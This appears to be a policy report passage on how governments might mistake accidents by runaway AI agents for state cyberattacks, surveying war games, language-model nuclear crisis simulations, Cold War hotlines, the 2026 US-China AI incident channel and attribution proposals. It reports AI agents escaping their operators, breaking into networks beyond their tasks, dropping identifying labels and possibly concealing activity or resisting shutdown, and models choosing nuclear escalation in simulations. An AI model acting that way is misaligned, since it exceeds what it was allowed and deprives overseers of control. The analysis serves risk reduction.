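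War games give players more time and a group to argue with. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour was stirring up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

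The organisers randomly varied whether a team had a way to hack the neighbour's nuclear command system and whether it learned that the neighbour could hack its own. Some teams had both conditions, and some had neither. The researchers wanted to know whether fear of being hacked would push teams to use nuclear weapons before they lost control of them.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Every team that used them had been given the ability to hack the neighbour. Of the teams that could hack but not be hacked, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those that could both hack and be hacked. Many players whose systems were vulnerable said this made them more careful, some because they doubted their weapons would work.

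Overconfidence in hacking did more harm than fear of being hacked. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that could hack without being hacked did so, often as part of a wider campaign to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. A little over 30 per cent of the teams that could not hack included hacking in their plans anyway. Schneider and colleagues had described the hacking tool and the vulnerability in similarly uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the tool and play down the vulnerability.

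The players were uncertain about whether weapons would work and how long a hacking tool would last, but they always knew who their enemy was. People sometimes cite results like these as evidence that uncertainty makes leaders cautious, but the game can't show whether doubt about the culprit would do so. Still, if players can be this overconfident about a tool they don't have, officials could be overconfident about an attribution too.

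Some teams tried to protect themselves by automating nuclear retaliation or delegating it to lower commanders. One team told its commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such orders, an AI agent that accidentally got into the command system and disabled it could start a nuclear war before leaders had tried to find out where it came from.

A closer test of mistaken attribution would give every team the same failed payment system and traces. The organisers could tell half the teams that laboratories had recently lost control of AI agents, then compare how many teams in each half checked for an accident before retaliating. They could also let the wrongly accused state respond, because a mistake is most dangerous when both sides feel wronged.

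### What past cyber disputes show

Real governments have mostly behaved like the cautious players. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the political scientist Brandon Valeriano and his co-author Benjamin Jensen examined cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 and found few aggressive attacks meant to have a dramatic, decisive effect. They wrote that "attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them."

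In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) argue from simulations and surveys that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis, because a government can respond to a rival without sending aircraft or troops. This fits the slow and mostly mild penalties that governments have imposed for hacking.

The record reflects restraint by attackers as well as victims. States have usually chosen operations that they expected their rivals to tolerate, and their rivals have usually tolerated them. A runaway AI agent does not choose its actions on that basis. The accidents of 2026 did limited damage, but nobody had planned to keep it within what a rival would tolerate. The record is therefore better evidence of how victims respond to mild operations than of how they would respond to a severe accident.

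The data also contain little information about mistakes. If a government wrongly blamed a rival but took no action, researchers would probably record an ordinary dispute or nothing at all. The data also end in 2016, before states or criminals had AI agents that could carry out most of an attack.

Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations have worked like a pressure-release valve since the end of the Cold War, because they give leaders nonlethal options, but that the risks could change quickly if relations between states got worse. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) similarly accepts that studies have found little link between cyberattacks and escalation, but warns that a government in a crisis might mistake spying for preparation for an attack. The payment case takes place in the second week of a standoff, when evidence from peacetime is least useful.

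### Language models in place of leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models, which can play many games cheaply. Simulations from 2024 used models that are now several generations old, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models, though they are no longer the latest either. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and a version of Gemini played leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises.

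Payne's simulation included accidents. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. The simulation disclosed the accident to that model but showed its opponent only the action. Payne wanted to test whether models could explain an accident and whether their opponents could tell it from aggression.

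A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne used these accidents. The accidents could only make an action more severe. They happened 46 times and affected 86 per cent of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, and accidents caused two of those wars by escalating GPT-5.2 moves that were already extreme. The post objects that Payne still described GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

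The criticism is right about measuring the models' choices, since a count of how often they choose nuclear war should leave out the wars that a random number generator started. But accidents that only escalate are a reasonable choice for studying misread accidents, because an accident that weakens an attack is unlikely to provoke retaliation. The two accidental wars don't help with that either, because the game ended before anyone could explain. It would be more useful to compare how opponents reacted to the other 44 accidents with how they reacted to deliberate moves of the same severity.

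Even a good result would be weak evidence of how human leaders would act, because a model has no voters or generals to answer to and loses nothing if its imaginary country is destroyed. These simulations are more relevant to governments that ask language models for advice in a crisis. A model that often mistook accidents for aggression would be a dangerous adviser, even if it rarely recommended nuclear war.

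### Will restraint last?

The strongest evidence that leaders would hold back after a mistaken attribution comes from a study of public cyber intrusions in the Gulf, cited by Sukin and Hedgecock. It found that states chose face-saving, de-escalatory responses even when they were highly confident about who had attacked them. This suggests that governments have reasons besides doubt to hold back, such as the harm a wider conflict would cause, and those reasons would still apply if they confidently blamed the wrong state.

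Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the risks of AI in nuclear systems could make militaries and leaders more careful, because militaries want systems that work and leaders want to keep control over escalation. Horowitz thinks this depends on whether a state is confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Schelling's point about waiting for better evidence rests on the same confidence, although Horowitz is not writing about blame for cyber incidents. Horowitz also expects people to trust new AI systems too much at first, and those systems could include tools that ministers use to identify who is behind an attack.

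Those who expect the pattern to break cite the speed of AI-driven attacks, the physical damage they could do, and the chance that agents escape their operators. Speed alone is the least convincing reason, because a fast intrusion doesn't force the victim to respond quickly. It matters much more if a government has automated its response or told junior commanders to act without asking for approval.

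Physical damage is a better reason to worry, because Leal and Musgrave found that demands for a harsher response grow with the harm. A government that has tolerated years of spying may respond more harshly to a week of hospital deaths. However, in Kreps and Schneider's experiment, people were more forgiving of a cyberattack than of a physical attack with the same effects, so a fatal AI accident might provoke less anger than a bomb that killed as many people.

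Escaped agents could also make serious incidents more common. Some researchers expect AI agents that can attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. A simple extrapolation put their arrival between 2028 and 2030, assuming the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months, so these agents may arrive sooner.

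The same researchers expect fear of escalation to keep restraining states that use such agents. They also think an early agent is unlikely to survive long on its own, because it would have to find computing power, resist shutdown and keep pursuing its own goals. But an agent doesn't need to survive long to be mistaken for a deliberate attacker, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Even if each mistaken attribution is very unlikely to lead to the use of force, the risk could add up over many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each mistake has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to force. The chance that at least one does so would be about 1 per cent over ten mistakes and 63 per cent over 1,000.

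But the chance per accident should fall as officials get used to AI accidents. Suppose the analyst in the payment case had started with a probability of 45 per cent for the state, 25 for criminals and 30 for a runaway agent. The same evidence would then put the probability that the state was responsible at 47 per cent instead of 76, and in the model of Baliga and colleagues, the government would retaliate only if *y* were above 0.53. Officials can learn from past incidents only if somebody tells them which ones were accidents, and in 2026 that sometimes took months.

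Leaders have the least opportunity to learn from mistakes involving military networks. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that complex networks, and the entangled ones that worry Acton, make inadvertent escalation more likely. If a stray AI agent disabled such a network, and the government had given its commanders the same orders as the one team in the war game, nobody who might doubt the attribution would take part in the decision about how to respond.

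## Can hotlines and incident agreements correct a mistake in time?

A government about to retaliate against the wrong state may hold back if someone who knows the truth reaches it in time and it believes the message. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several channels for such messages during the Cold War, and in September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on one for AI incidents. These channels have worked best when the sender knew what had happened and the receiver wanted to hear it. After an AI accident, the sender's government may know nothing about it for weeks, and a faster channel can't shorten that delay.

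### What the Cold War agreements required

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June and opened it in August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so leaders had time to translate a message and think about it. The agreement required each government to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader, but not to send any.

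In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards the ship and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt. The message plausibly made Soviet and Egyptian commanders less likely to misread the flight, though nobody can know whether they would have done so without it. Johnson could send the message within hours because the aircraft were his own and he knew why they were there.

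In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create such a risk. Each had to give advance notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either government could ask the other for information.

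The word "unexplained" is the most useful part of the agreement for AI accidents, because it means a government must send a warning before knowing the cause. The agreement didn't prevent the quarrel over NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, but in October 1986 Moscow behaved much as the agreement's drafters had hoped. An explosion in a missile tube crippled the Soviet submarine K-219 near Bermuda. The Soviet government told Washington the next day and gave assurances that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. It had strong reasons to be open, since Mikhail Gorbachev was about to meet Ronald Reagan in Iceland and had been heavily criticised that spring for his government's silence over the Chernobyl accident.

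The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed each other. Commanders had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships, and use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby. The navies also exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and met every year to review complaints. These meetings let officers settle most disputes without involving politicians or the press.

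American naval officials reported that serious incidents became less common after 1972, and the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a "quiet success" in 1985. Some of the improvement may have come from better US-Soviet relations in the 1970s, but the annual meetings continued after relations worsened again. The agreement could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

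The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, agreed in September 1987, gave the American and Soviet governments permanent offices in Washington and Moscow for routine messages. Staff worked around the clock, at first mainly passing on notices of missile launches and later handling notifications under arms-control treaties. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty alone between 2011 and early 2023, most of them reports about moving or inspecting weapons. This daily contact helps in an emergency because staff already know that the equipment works and who is at the other end.

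### The warning centre that never opened

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to build a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share data from their missile-warning systems. One reason was the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. An officer who saw a suspicious launch could have asked a colleague across the room what the other country's sensors showed.

Russian and American officers had already tried this at a temporary centre in Colorado over the New Year of 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date. The permanent centre never opened. The governments argued for years about taxes and about who would pay if something went wrong during construction, and then relations deteriorated. Governments tend to build such centres when they are frightened or on friendly terms. At other times, a dispute that has little to do with missiles, such as one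 over a tax exemption, can be enough to stop them.

### Links for cyber incidents

The United States and Russia extended their arrangements to cover cyber incidents in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent questions about serious incidents, and a telephone line would connect senior White House and Kremlin security officials. Either government could use these links to ask about an intrusion before accusing anyone.

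The best-known message sent over them was an accusation. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow against interfering further. Officials described this as the first use of the cyber link. The message got through quickly, but its effect is unclear. American officials said they saw no attempt to disrupt the vote count on election day, but prosecutors later alleged that shortly before the election Russian officers sent more than 100 malicious emails to people who ran elections in Florida. Russia may also never have planned to disrupt the count, so the lack of an observed attempt does not show that the warning worked.

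In September 2015, Barack Obama and China's president, Xi Jinping, promised a hotline for complaints about how either country handled requests for help with cybercrime, such as a request to preserve evidence. It would have been unsuitable for asking whether a power cut was the start of a war. The governments reported setting it up in 2016, but the talks it belonged to lapsed after 2017, and there is little public evidence that anyone used it to resolve a serious dispute.

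Groups of states have also agreed on confidence-building measures, meant to keep rivals from misreading each other. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, adopted 11 such measures for cyberspace in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under these measures, which are all voluntary, members are supposed to name a contact point, keep its details up to date and consult one another when a cyber incident could cause political or military tension.

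The United Nations opened a global directory of contact points in May 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. Each can name a diplomat and a technical expert, and the UN sends test messages to check that someone replies. In the payment case, this directory could matter more than any hotline between two great powers, because it lets a government find the right office in a country it rarely deals with. But a contact who answers a test message may not have the authority to say anything useful about a real incident.

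### Calls that nobody took or made

Leaders may not answer a hotline in a crisis. The US and Chinese presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but when President Clinton tried to reach Jiang Zemin to apologise for the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang did not take the call until a week later.

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island without permission. Senior Chinese officials did not answer American diplomats' calls for hours, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United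 States had not created a "proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The 2001 silence was probably bureaucratic, since Chinese officials are reluctant to speak before their leaders settle on a position, but the 2023 refusal was a political choice. Some Chinese strategists also argue that reliable crisis links would encourage the United States to keep taking risks near China's coast. That argument has some merit, but a stray AI agent isn't a risk that Washington chose to take, and Beijing would benefit just as much from being able to explain quickly if the agent were Chinese.

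The balloon also shows how hard it is to use a partly true explanation. China called it a civilian weather balloon that the wind had blown off course. American officials were confident that it was a surveillance balloon, but later concluded that it had not collected intelligence over the United States and that winds may well have pushed it there. If so, China's explanation of how the balloon got there was true, but it was useless because China had lied about what the balloon was.

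A state that causes an accident may not use the hotline. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The two armies had a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not used it. Pakistan had tracked the missile and did not retaliate. India admitted the mistake two days later and blamed a technical malfunction, although Indian officers had known within minutes what had happened. It is optimistic to expect a government to admit a mistake faster when a private company's software caused the accident.

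### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States made its proposal first, on 20 September 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested to Vice-Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, which took place in Manhattan.

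Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling these talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The two governments had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not continue.

Xi was in Washington later that week, and both governments announced the agreement when the visit ended. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two texts. On 25 September, the White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. China's text, published a day later, uses "AI incidents" and is otherwise almost the same, though it schedules the next dialogue "in November 2026" rather than "by November 2026". The difference in name is probably harmless, since the White House uses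 SI for the technology in general. Neither text defines an incident, which is a bigger problem.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. If a missing agent turned up in a military network, that link might matter more than the AI channel. Trump showed limited enthusiasm, writing of super intelligence before the summit that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasts such public statements with the talks officials were holding at the same time.

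Bessent described the plan again on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel, what either government had to report, or what should happen after an alert.

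Public accounts of Trump and Xi's 19 November meeting in Shenzhen leave the same gaps. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI safety risks, but it does not mention the channel. Trump told NBC that the two had agreed on minimum guardrails but did not define them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is also unclear whether officials held the promised November dialogue as a separate session. They may have agreed on details in private, but a laboratory that lost an agent tomorrow could not learn from any public document whether its government would want to send an alert.

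Bessent announced something more definite the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This would help if a navy's AI system were about to fire by itself, but not in the payment case, where nobody ordered the break-in and human officials would choose the retaliation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to announce who will answer the hotline.

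The choice of staff matters because the first dialogue ran through trade officials. They know each other well and meet often, unlike most crisis contacts. But an alert sent to a treasury still has to reach the people weighing a response, and a government annoyed about tariffs could suspend the arrangement. China has cut off military talks over unrelated disputes before, most recently after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

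### What would count as an incident?

Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models. The channel should also let governments ask questions, as the 1971 agreement and the 2013 cyber links did, because a Chinese ministry that finds an unknown intruder does not know whose model it is, or whether it is a model at all.

The original threshold, a national security event, may also be too high. OpenAI's agents did not seem to threaten anyone's national security when they copied aggregate health statistics in Australia or filled a code library with council agendas. But such incidents can become dangerous because of what the victim believes about them. A better test would be whether the other government might mistake the incident for a hostile act if it found the traces on its own. A stray agent in a foreign ministry would meet that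 test even if it had done no damage.

If the threshold for alerts is low, governments might send so many that officials stop reading them. That seems manageable, since the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled thousands of routine messages a year. Frequent AI alerts would at least give governments a count of accidents, which they lack today. Companies and intelligence agencies are likely to object more strongly, because a rival would learn something about an American or Chinese laboratory's weaknesses from every alert.

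The channel also connects only two governments. Suppose the rival in the payment case is China. The United States could tell China the truth over the new line, but China already knows it is innocent. The United States has to tell the European government, through NATO or an ordinary embassy, because that government won't believe it from China.

### Earlier proposals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems in *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for CNAS. They modeled it on the 1972 naval agreement, because a crewless ship or aircraft that behaves unexpectedly near a rival's forces poses much the same problem as a reckless captain. They also suggested that states mark their autonomous vehicles, keep them out of some areas, and share information about how they test them.

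These ideas suit vehicles better than software agents. A foreign captain can tell from a drone's agreed lights and markings that no human is steering it. A laboratory could, and perhaps should, make its test agents identify themselves with every request. But an agent working around restrictions may drop the label, and a spy could copy it. The label would help most with clumsy accidents, which were common in 2026.

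In 2023 Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. The measures included crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents between laboratories as well as governments. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* covers later proposals for a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, human control over serious cyberattacks and a ban on touching nuclear systems. The headline's "minutes" would be accurate for an intrusion into missile-warning networks, but most AI accidents would leave governments days to talk if they chose to use that time.

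In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts as a precedent. He also warns that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for sending an alert and no common idea of how to respond to one, so either could still misread a technical fault as an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking". The record of the risk reduction centres supports this, because they did most of their work when nothing was wrong.

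### Ships, reactors and AI agents

A government can't warn another state about an AI agent if nobody has noticed that the agent is missing. In 1972 an American admiral could find out where every American warship was and order its captain to stop. The White House doesn't have that kind of information about the agents that private laboratories are running, and in July 2026 OpenAI didn't know what its own agents were doing.

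Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory takes five days to discover an accident, its lawyers take another day to tell Washington, and Washington takes a day to tell the victim through ordinary diplomatic channels. A perfect hotline would cut the last step to minutes, so the victim would learn the truth after six days rather than seven. If Washington asked every major laboratory to search its logs on the first day, and one found the agent responsible that evening, the victim could know by the second or third day even without a hotline.

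Nuclear power stations are a closer comparison than warships, because private companies run many of them and their accidents can cross borders. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for more than two days. Workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation on their shoes and at first suspected their own reactor. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a government to notify any country the accident may affect, even if the reactor belongs to a private company under its jurisdiction. The first notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and the government adds the cause and expected course when it learns them.

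The convention works partly because governments license reactors and require operators to report trouble. An AI treaty modelled on it would need similar domestic rules, and the existing ones have gaps. California's rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but its rules mainly concern damage to Chinese networks, so a Chinese laboratory might not think it had to report an agent that broke into a foreign network. The convention also works because any country with a detector can confirm that radiation has arrived, whereas an AI agent might conceal its activity.

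Navies also had the advantage that American and Soviet sailors both wanted to avoid drowning in a collision, and neither navy revealed much by reporting one. A laboratory that reports losing control of an agent reveals what its models can do and how badly it contained them. A victim that asks about an intrusion reveals that it has noticed, which may let a real spy escape. Governments will sometimes keep these secrets and risk a misunderstanding, especially when they think one is unlikely.

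### When "it was an accident" is a lie

Leaders have lied over crisis links before. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest to Leonid Brezhnev about the invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the Soviet troops. Those troops had just killed the Afghan president, and Carter publicly called Brezhnev's claim false.

A claim of accident is more believable if it arrives before the victim has found anything. Suppose officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a state operation, and that the government responsible warns the victim early in 60 per cent of real accidents. Suppose states send a false early warning in only 2 per cent of their operations, because a warning would prompt the victim to search its networks. An early warning would then raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 97 per cent.

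After the victim has complained, the same claim of an accident is much weaker evidence. An innocent government might now plead accident nine times in ten and a guilty one six times in ten, so the plea would raise the probability of innocence only from 50 to 60 per cent. Governments that wait for certainty before sending a warning may send it too late to be believed. That is a good reason to copy the 1971 rule and report incidents that are still unexplained.

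A state could try to cover for an operation by falsely reporting a runaway agent in advance. But it would have to tell the victim where to look, and the victim might then find evidence that contradicted the story. If the warning was vague, the victim could reasonably dismiss it. Early warnings therefore deserve trust roughly in proportion to how much they help the victim catch the agent.

### What a useful notification would contain

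The nuclear accident convention suggests sending a short first message within hours and adding to it later. The table applies this approach to the payment case, assuming the laboratory notices on the first day that an agent is missing but doesn't know where it went.

| Item | In the payment case |
|---|---|
| What happened, and how sure the sender is | An agent has left its test machine; nobody has confirmed any damage |
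| Times | When the laboratory last had control, and when it noticed the loss |
| The agent's task | A programming problem, unrelated to payments |
| Traces to search for | The addresses of the rented servers and the account names used to rent them |
| Current danger | The agent may still be running; the laboratory is trying to cut off its access to the model |
| What the sender doesn't know | Which systems the agent entered, and whether it left anything behind |
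| Evidence | The laboratory has stopped deleting logs and will keep them for investigators |
| Contacts | An engineer and a government duty officer, reachable at any hour |

The server addresses are the most valuable item, because the finance ministry could find them in its own records within an hour. Sharing them carries some risk, because a hostile intelligence service could use them to choose where to plant false evidence. The laboratory should secure the servers first if it can do so quickly, and the sender might give the addresses only to governments whose networks the agent seems to have reached. The message doesn't need to include the model or the full details of any software flaw the agent exploited.

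A victim's question should reveal little, so that a guilty rival can't invent an accident to fit the evidence. The European government could give the time of the intrusion and a few addresses, and ask whether any laboratory in the other country recognised them. The other government would have a day to answer "yes", "no" or "not yet known". The last will often be the honest answer for a government that has to ask a dozen companies, and agreed wording would make it easier to give, even though it sounds evasive. The question should go to several governments at once, including friendly ones, since the useful "yes" in the payment case would come from Washington.

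Officials also need to know that a message is real. In November 2008, days after gunmen attacked Mumbai, a hoaxer posing as India's foreign minister called Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Voice-cloning software has since made such a call much easier to fake. Sending a written message over an authenticated line and having a second official confirm it by another route would take a few minutes longer, but would remove most of the danger of a hoax.

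The message must then reach whoever is about to act on the mistake, which Norway's rocket notice apparently failed to do in 1995. The UN's test messages show only whether the first contact replies. The United States and China could send a practice alert at an unannounced hour, perhaps during a holiday weekend, and time how long it takes to reach the officer or minister who could call off a response.

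## Who could verify the cause before a government responds?

If a government believes a rival has attacked it, it is usually better for it to wait while investigators look for the cause than to strike back at once, because a strike on the wrong state is hard to undo and most cyber incidents leave time for an inquiry. But an inquiry helps only if someone can find the cause and other governments believe the result. No official international body investigates the causes of cyber incidents, and after an AI accident the best evidence may belong to a private laboratory that nobody has asked for it.

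### When to wait

As before, the decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If *B* is the benefit of hitting the true culprit, *C* the cost of hitting an innocent state and *p* the probability of guilt, striking now is better than doing nothing when

*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If *B* is 1 and *C* is 9, the government should be more than 90 per cent sure before it strikes. In the payment case, the analyst who considered a runaway agent was 76 per cent sure, and the one who didn't was 95 per cent sure. The government should therefore hold back if it relies on the first analyst, but strike if it relies on the second.

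That rule leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose an investigation would certainly reveal the truth, but the delay would cause a loss of *D*. For a government that is 95 per cent sure, striking now has an expected value of 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.5. Waiting, and then striking only if the rival is guilty, has an expected value of 0.95 − *D*. The government should therefore wait if *D* is less than 0.45, nearly half of what it would gain by striking a guilty rival. If the investigation would clear an innocent rival only half the time, the limit falls to about 0.23.

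Waiting is dangerous when the attack is still doing damage that only a counterattack would stop, or when the government may soon lose its ability to respond. An intruder in a missile-warning network could create both problems. In the payment case, most of the harm during the five days falls on people who go without their wages or pensions, and attacking the rival would not get them paid. Even before it identifies a culprit, the government can make waiting safer by handing out emergency cash, disconnecting the damaged system and putting its own ships on alert.

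Political pressure is harder to reduce. A minister could promise on the first day to publish findings by a set date, which would at least give the public a reason for the delay.

### What governments have promised to check

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under one of these norms, states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution, and the nature and extent of the consequences. In 2021 a later group suggested that states also consider any consultations with the other state concerned. CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* reports that all UN members endorsed the 2015 norms in 2021, but warns that agreement on norms alone is not enough.

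Outsiders can't tell whether a government has followed the norm of considering all relevant information. An analyst who never thought of a runaway agent could honestly claim to have considered everything relevant. States could agree that relevant information includes answers from AI laboratories, but this would be slow in the UN's permanent forum on cyber issues, which decides by consensus. Lawfare describes progress on international law in the forum's predecessor as glacial. A few allies could adopt the practice much sooner.

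The 2015 experts also wrote that states should substantiate their accusations. But *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) points out that governments seldom release the evidence. *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) proposes a legal duty for governments that publicly blame another state to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim.

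The RubyGems case supports this idea, because outside researchers could trace the packages to OpenAI only by studying public evidence. But this took them four months, and Eichensehr's rule would not apply to a government that retaliated in secret. Lefebvre's *Cracking Attribution* (2018) considers evidence standards that a victim would have to meet before retaliating, which would in principle cover secret responses too. Jeremy Davis's *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution* proposes standards for judging both the attribution and the response.

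In May 2026, participants at a workshop in Geneva were still discussing whether "common evidentiary standards" were feasible, according to the Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026). They also worked through a case in which attackers flooded a country's public websites with traffic for weeks, disrupting municipal payments and health appointments. The organisers had told them that these were attacks, but officials in a real case would have to establish that first, since a misconfigured AI agent can also flood a service with requests.

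### Four plans for an independent body

The most ambitious plan was for a council of states that would attribute attacks and settle the resulting disputes. Healey, Mallery and colleagues proposed it in *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, a 2014 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In 2016, Microsoft proposed a body of experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

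*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) argued for leaving governments out of a shared attribution body, because they would be likely to steer it away from cases that might expose their own operations. Microsoft funded the study, which was done at RAND, another American research organisation. Shany and Schmitt (2020) were more cautious. They favoured something like the technical staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), but left most of the design to further research.

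| Plan | Members | Access to evidence | Standard of proof | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council (2014) | States | Advanced cyber powers help weaker ones | Consensus; the accused can answer a high-confidence finding | Attribution, advice on de-escalation, rulings on damages |
| Microsoft (2016) | Experts from governments and outside them | Little detail | No fixed threshold; other experts may review findings | Technical report, sometimes public |
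| RAND (2017) | 20 to 40 experts, no state representatives | The victim opens its networks; others may volunteer evidence | A stated level of confidence | Public report, with any dissent |
| Shany and Schmitt (2020) | Undecided | Undecided, but may include confidential sharing | Undecided | Findings of fact; publication undecided |

The RAND plan is the most practical of the four. Small teams, often fewer than ten people, would investigate, and other members would look for faults in their conclusions. The people and organisations concerned could respond before publication. A minority of members could vote to take a case, as four of the nine justices can on the US Supreme Court.

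Under RAND's rules, however, only a victim could ask for an investigation. In the payment case, the rival has the strongest reason to want one but could not request it. An AI version of the rules should let the accused ask too, although the request would be weak evidence of innocence. For example, Russia called for the OPCW to examine the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, which Britain blamed on it.

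### Why none became an official body

Shany and Schmitt discussed the idea at workshops with diplomats, officials, academics and company executives. They concluded that the states with the best cyber capabilities had little interest in it. Those states can investigate for themselves, and have allies and sanctions to support their accusations. Some also feared that clearer law would restrict their own operations but not those of less law-abiding rivals.

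Each plan had problems. Workshop participants thought that the Atlantic Council's body might become politicised and that its powers to settle disputes were too ambitious. Some people distrusted Microsoft's motives, and governments were reluctant to let non-state experts help decide whether a state was responsible. RAND's consortium would have given governments little influence over its work, and they could buy the same services from private companies anyway.

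Smaller states were more interested, because many of them can't investigate a serious intrusion alone or persuade others to act on their findings. The European government in the payment case might well be one of them. These states would gain the most from such a body, but they also have the least power to create it.

Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation set up the CyberPeace Institute in 2019. It helps civilian victims and studies cyberattacks, but Eichensehr notes that it planned not to attribute them to states.

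### Secrets, vetoes and speed

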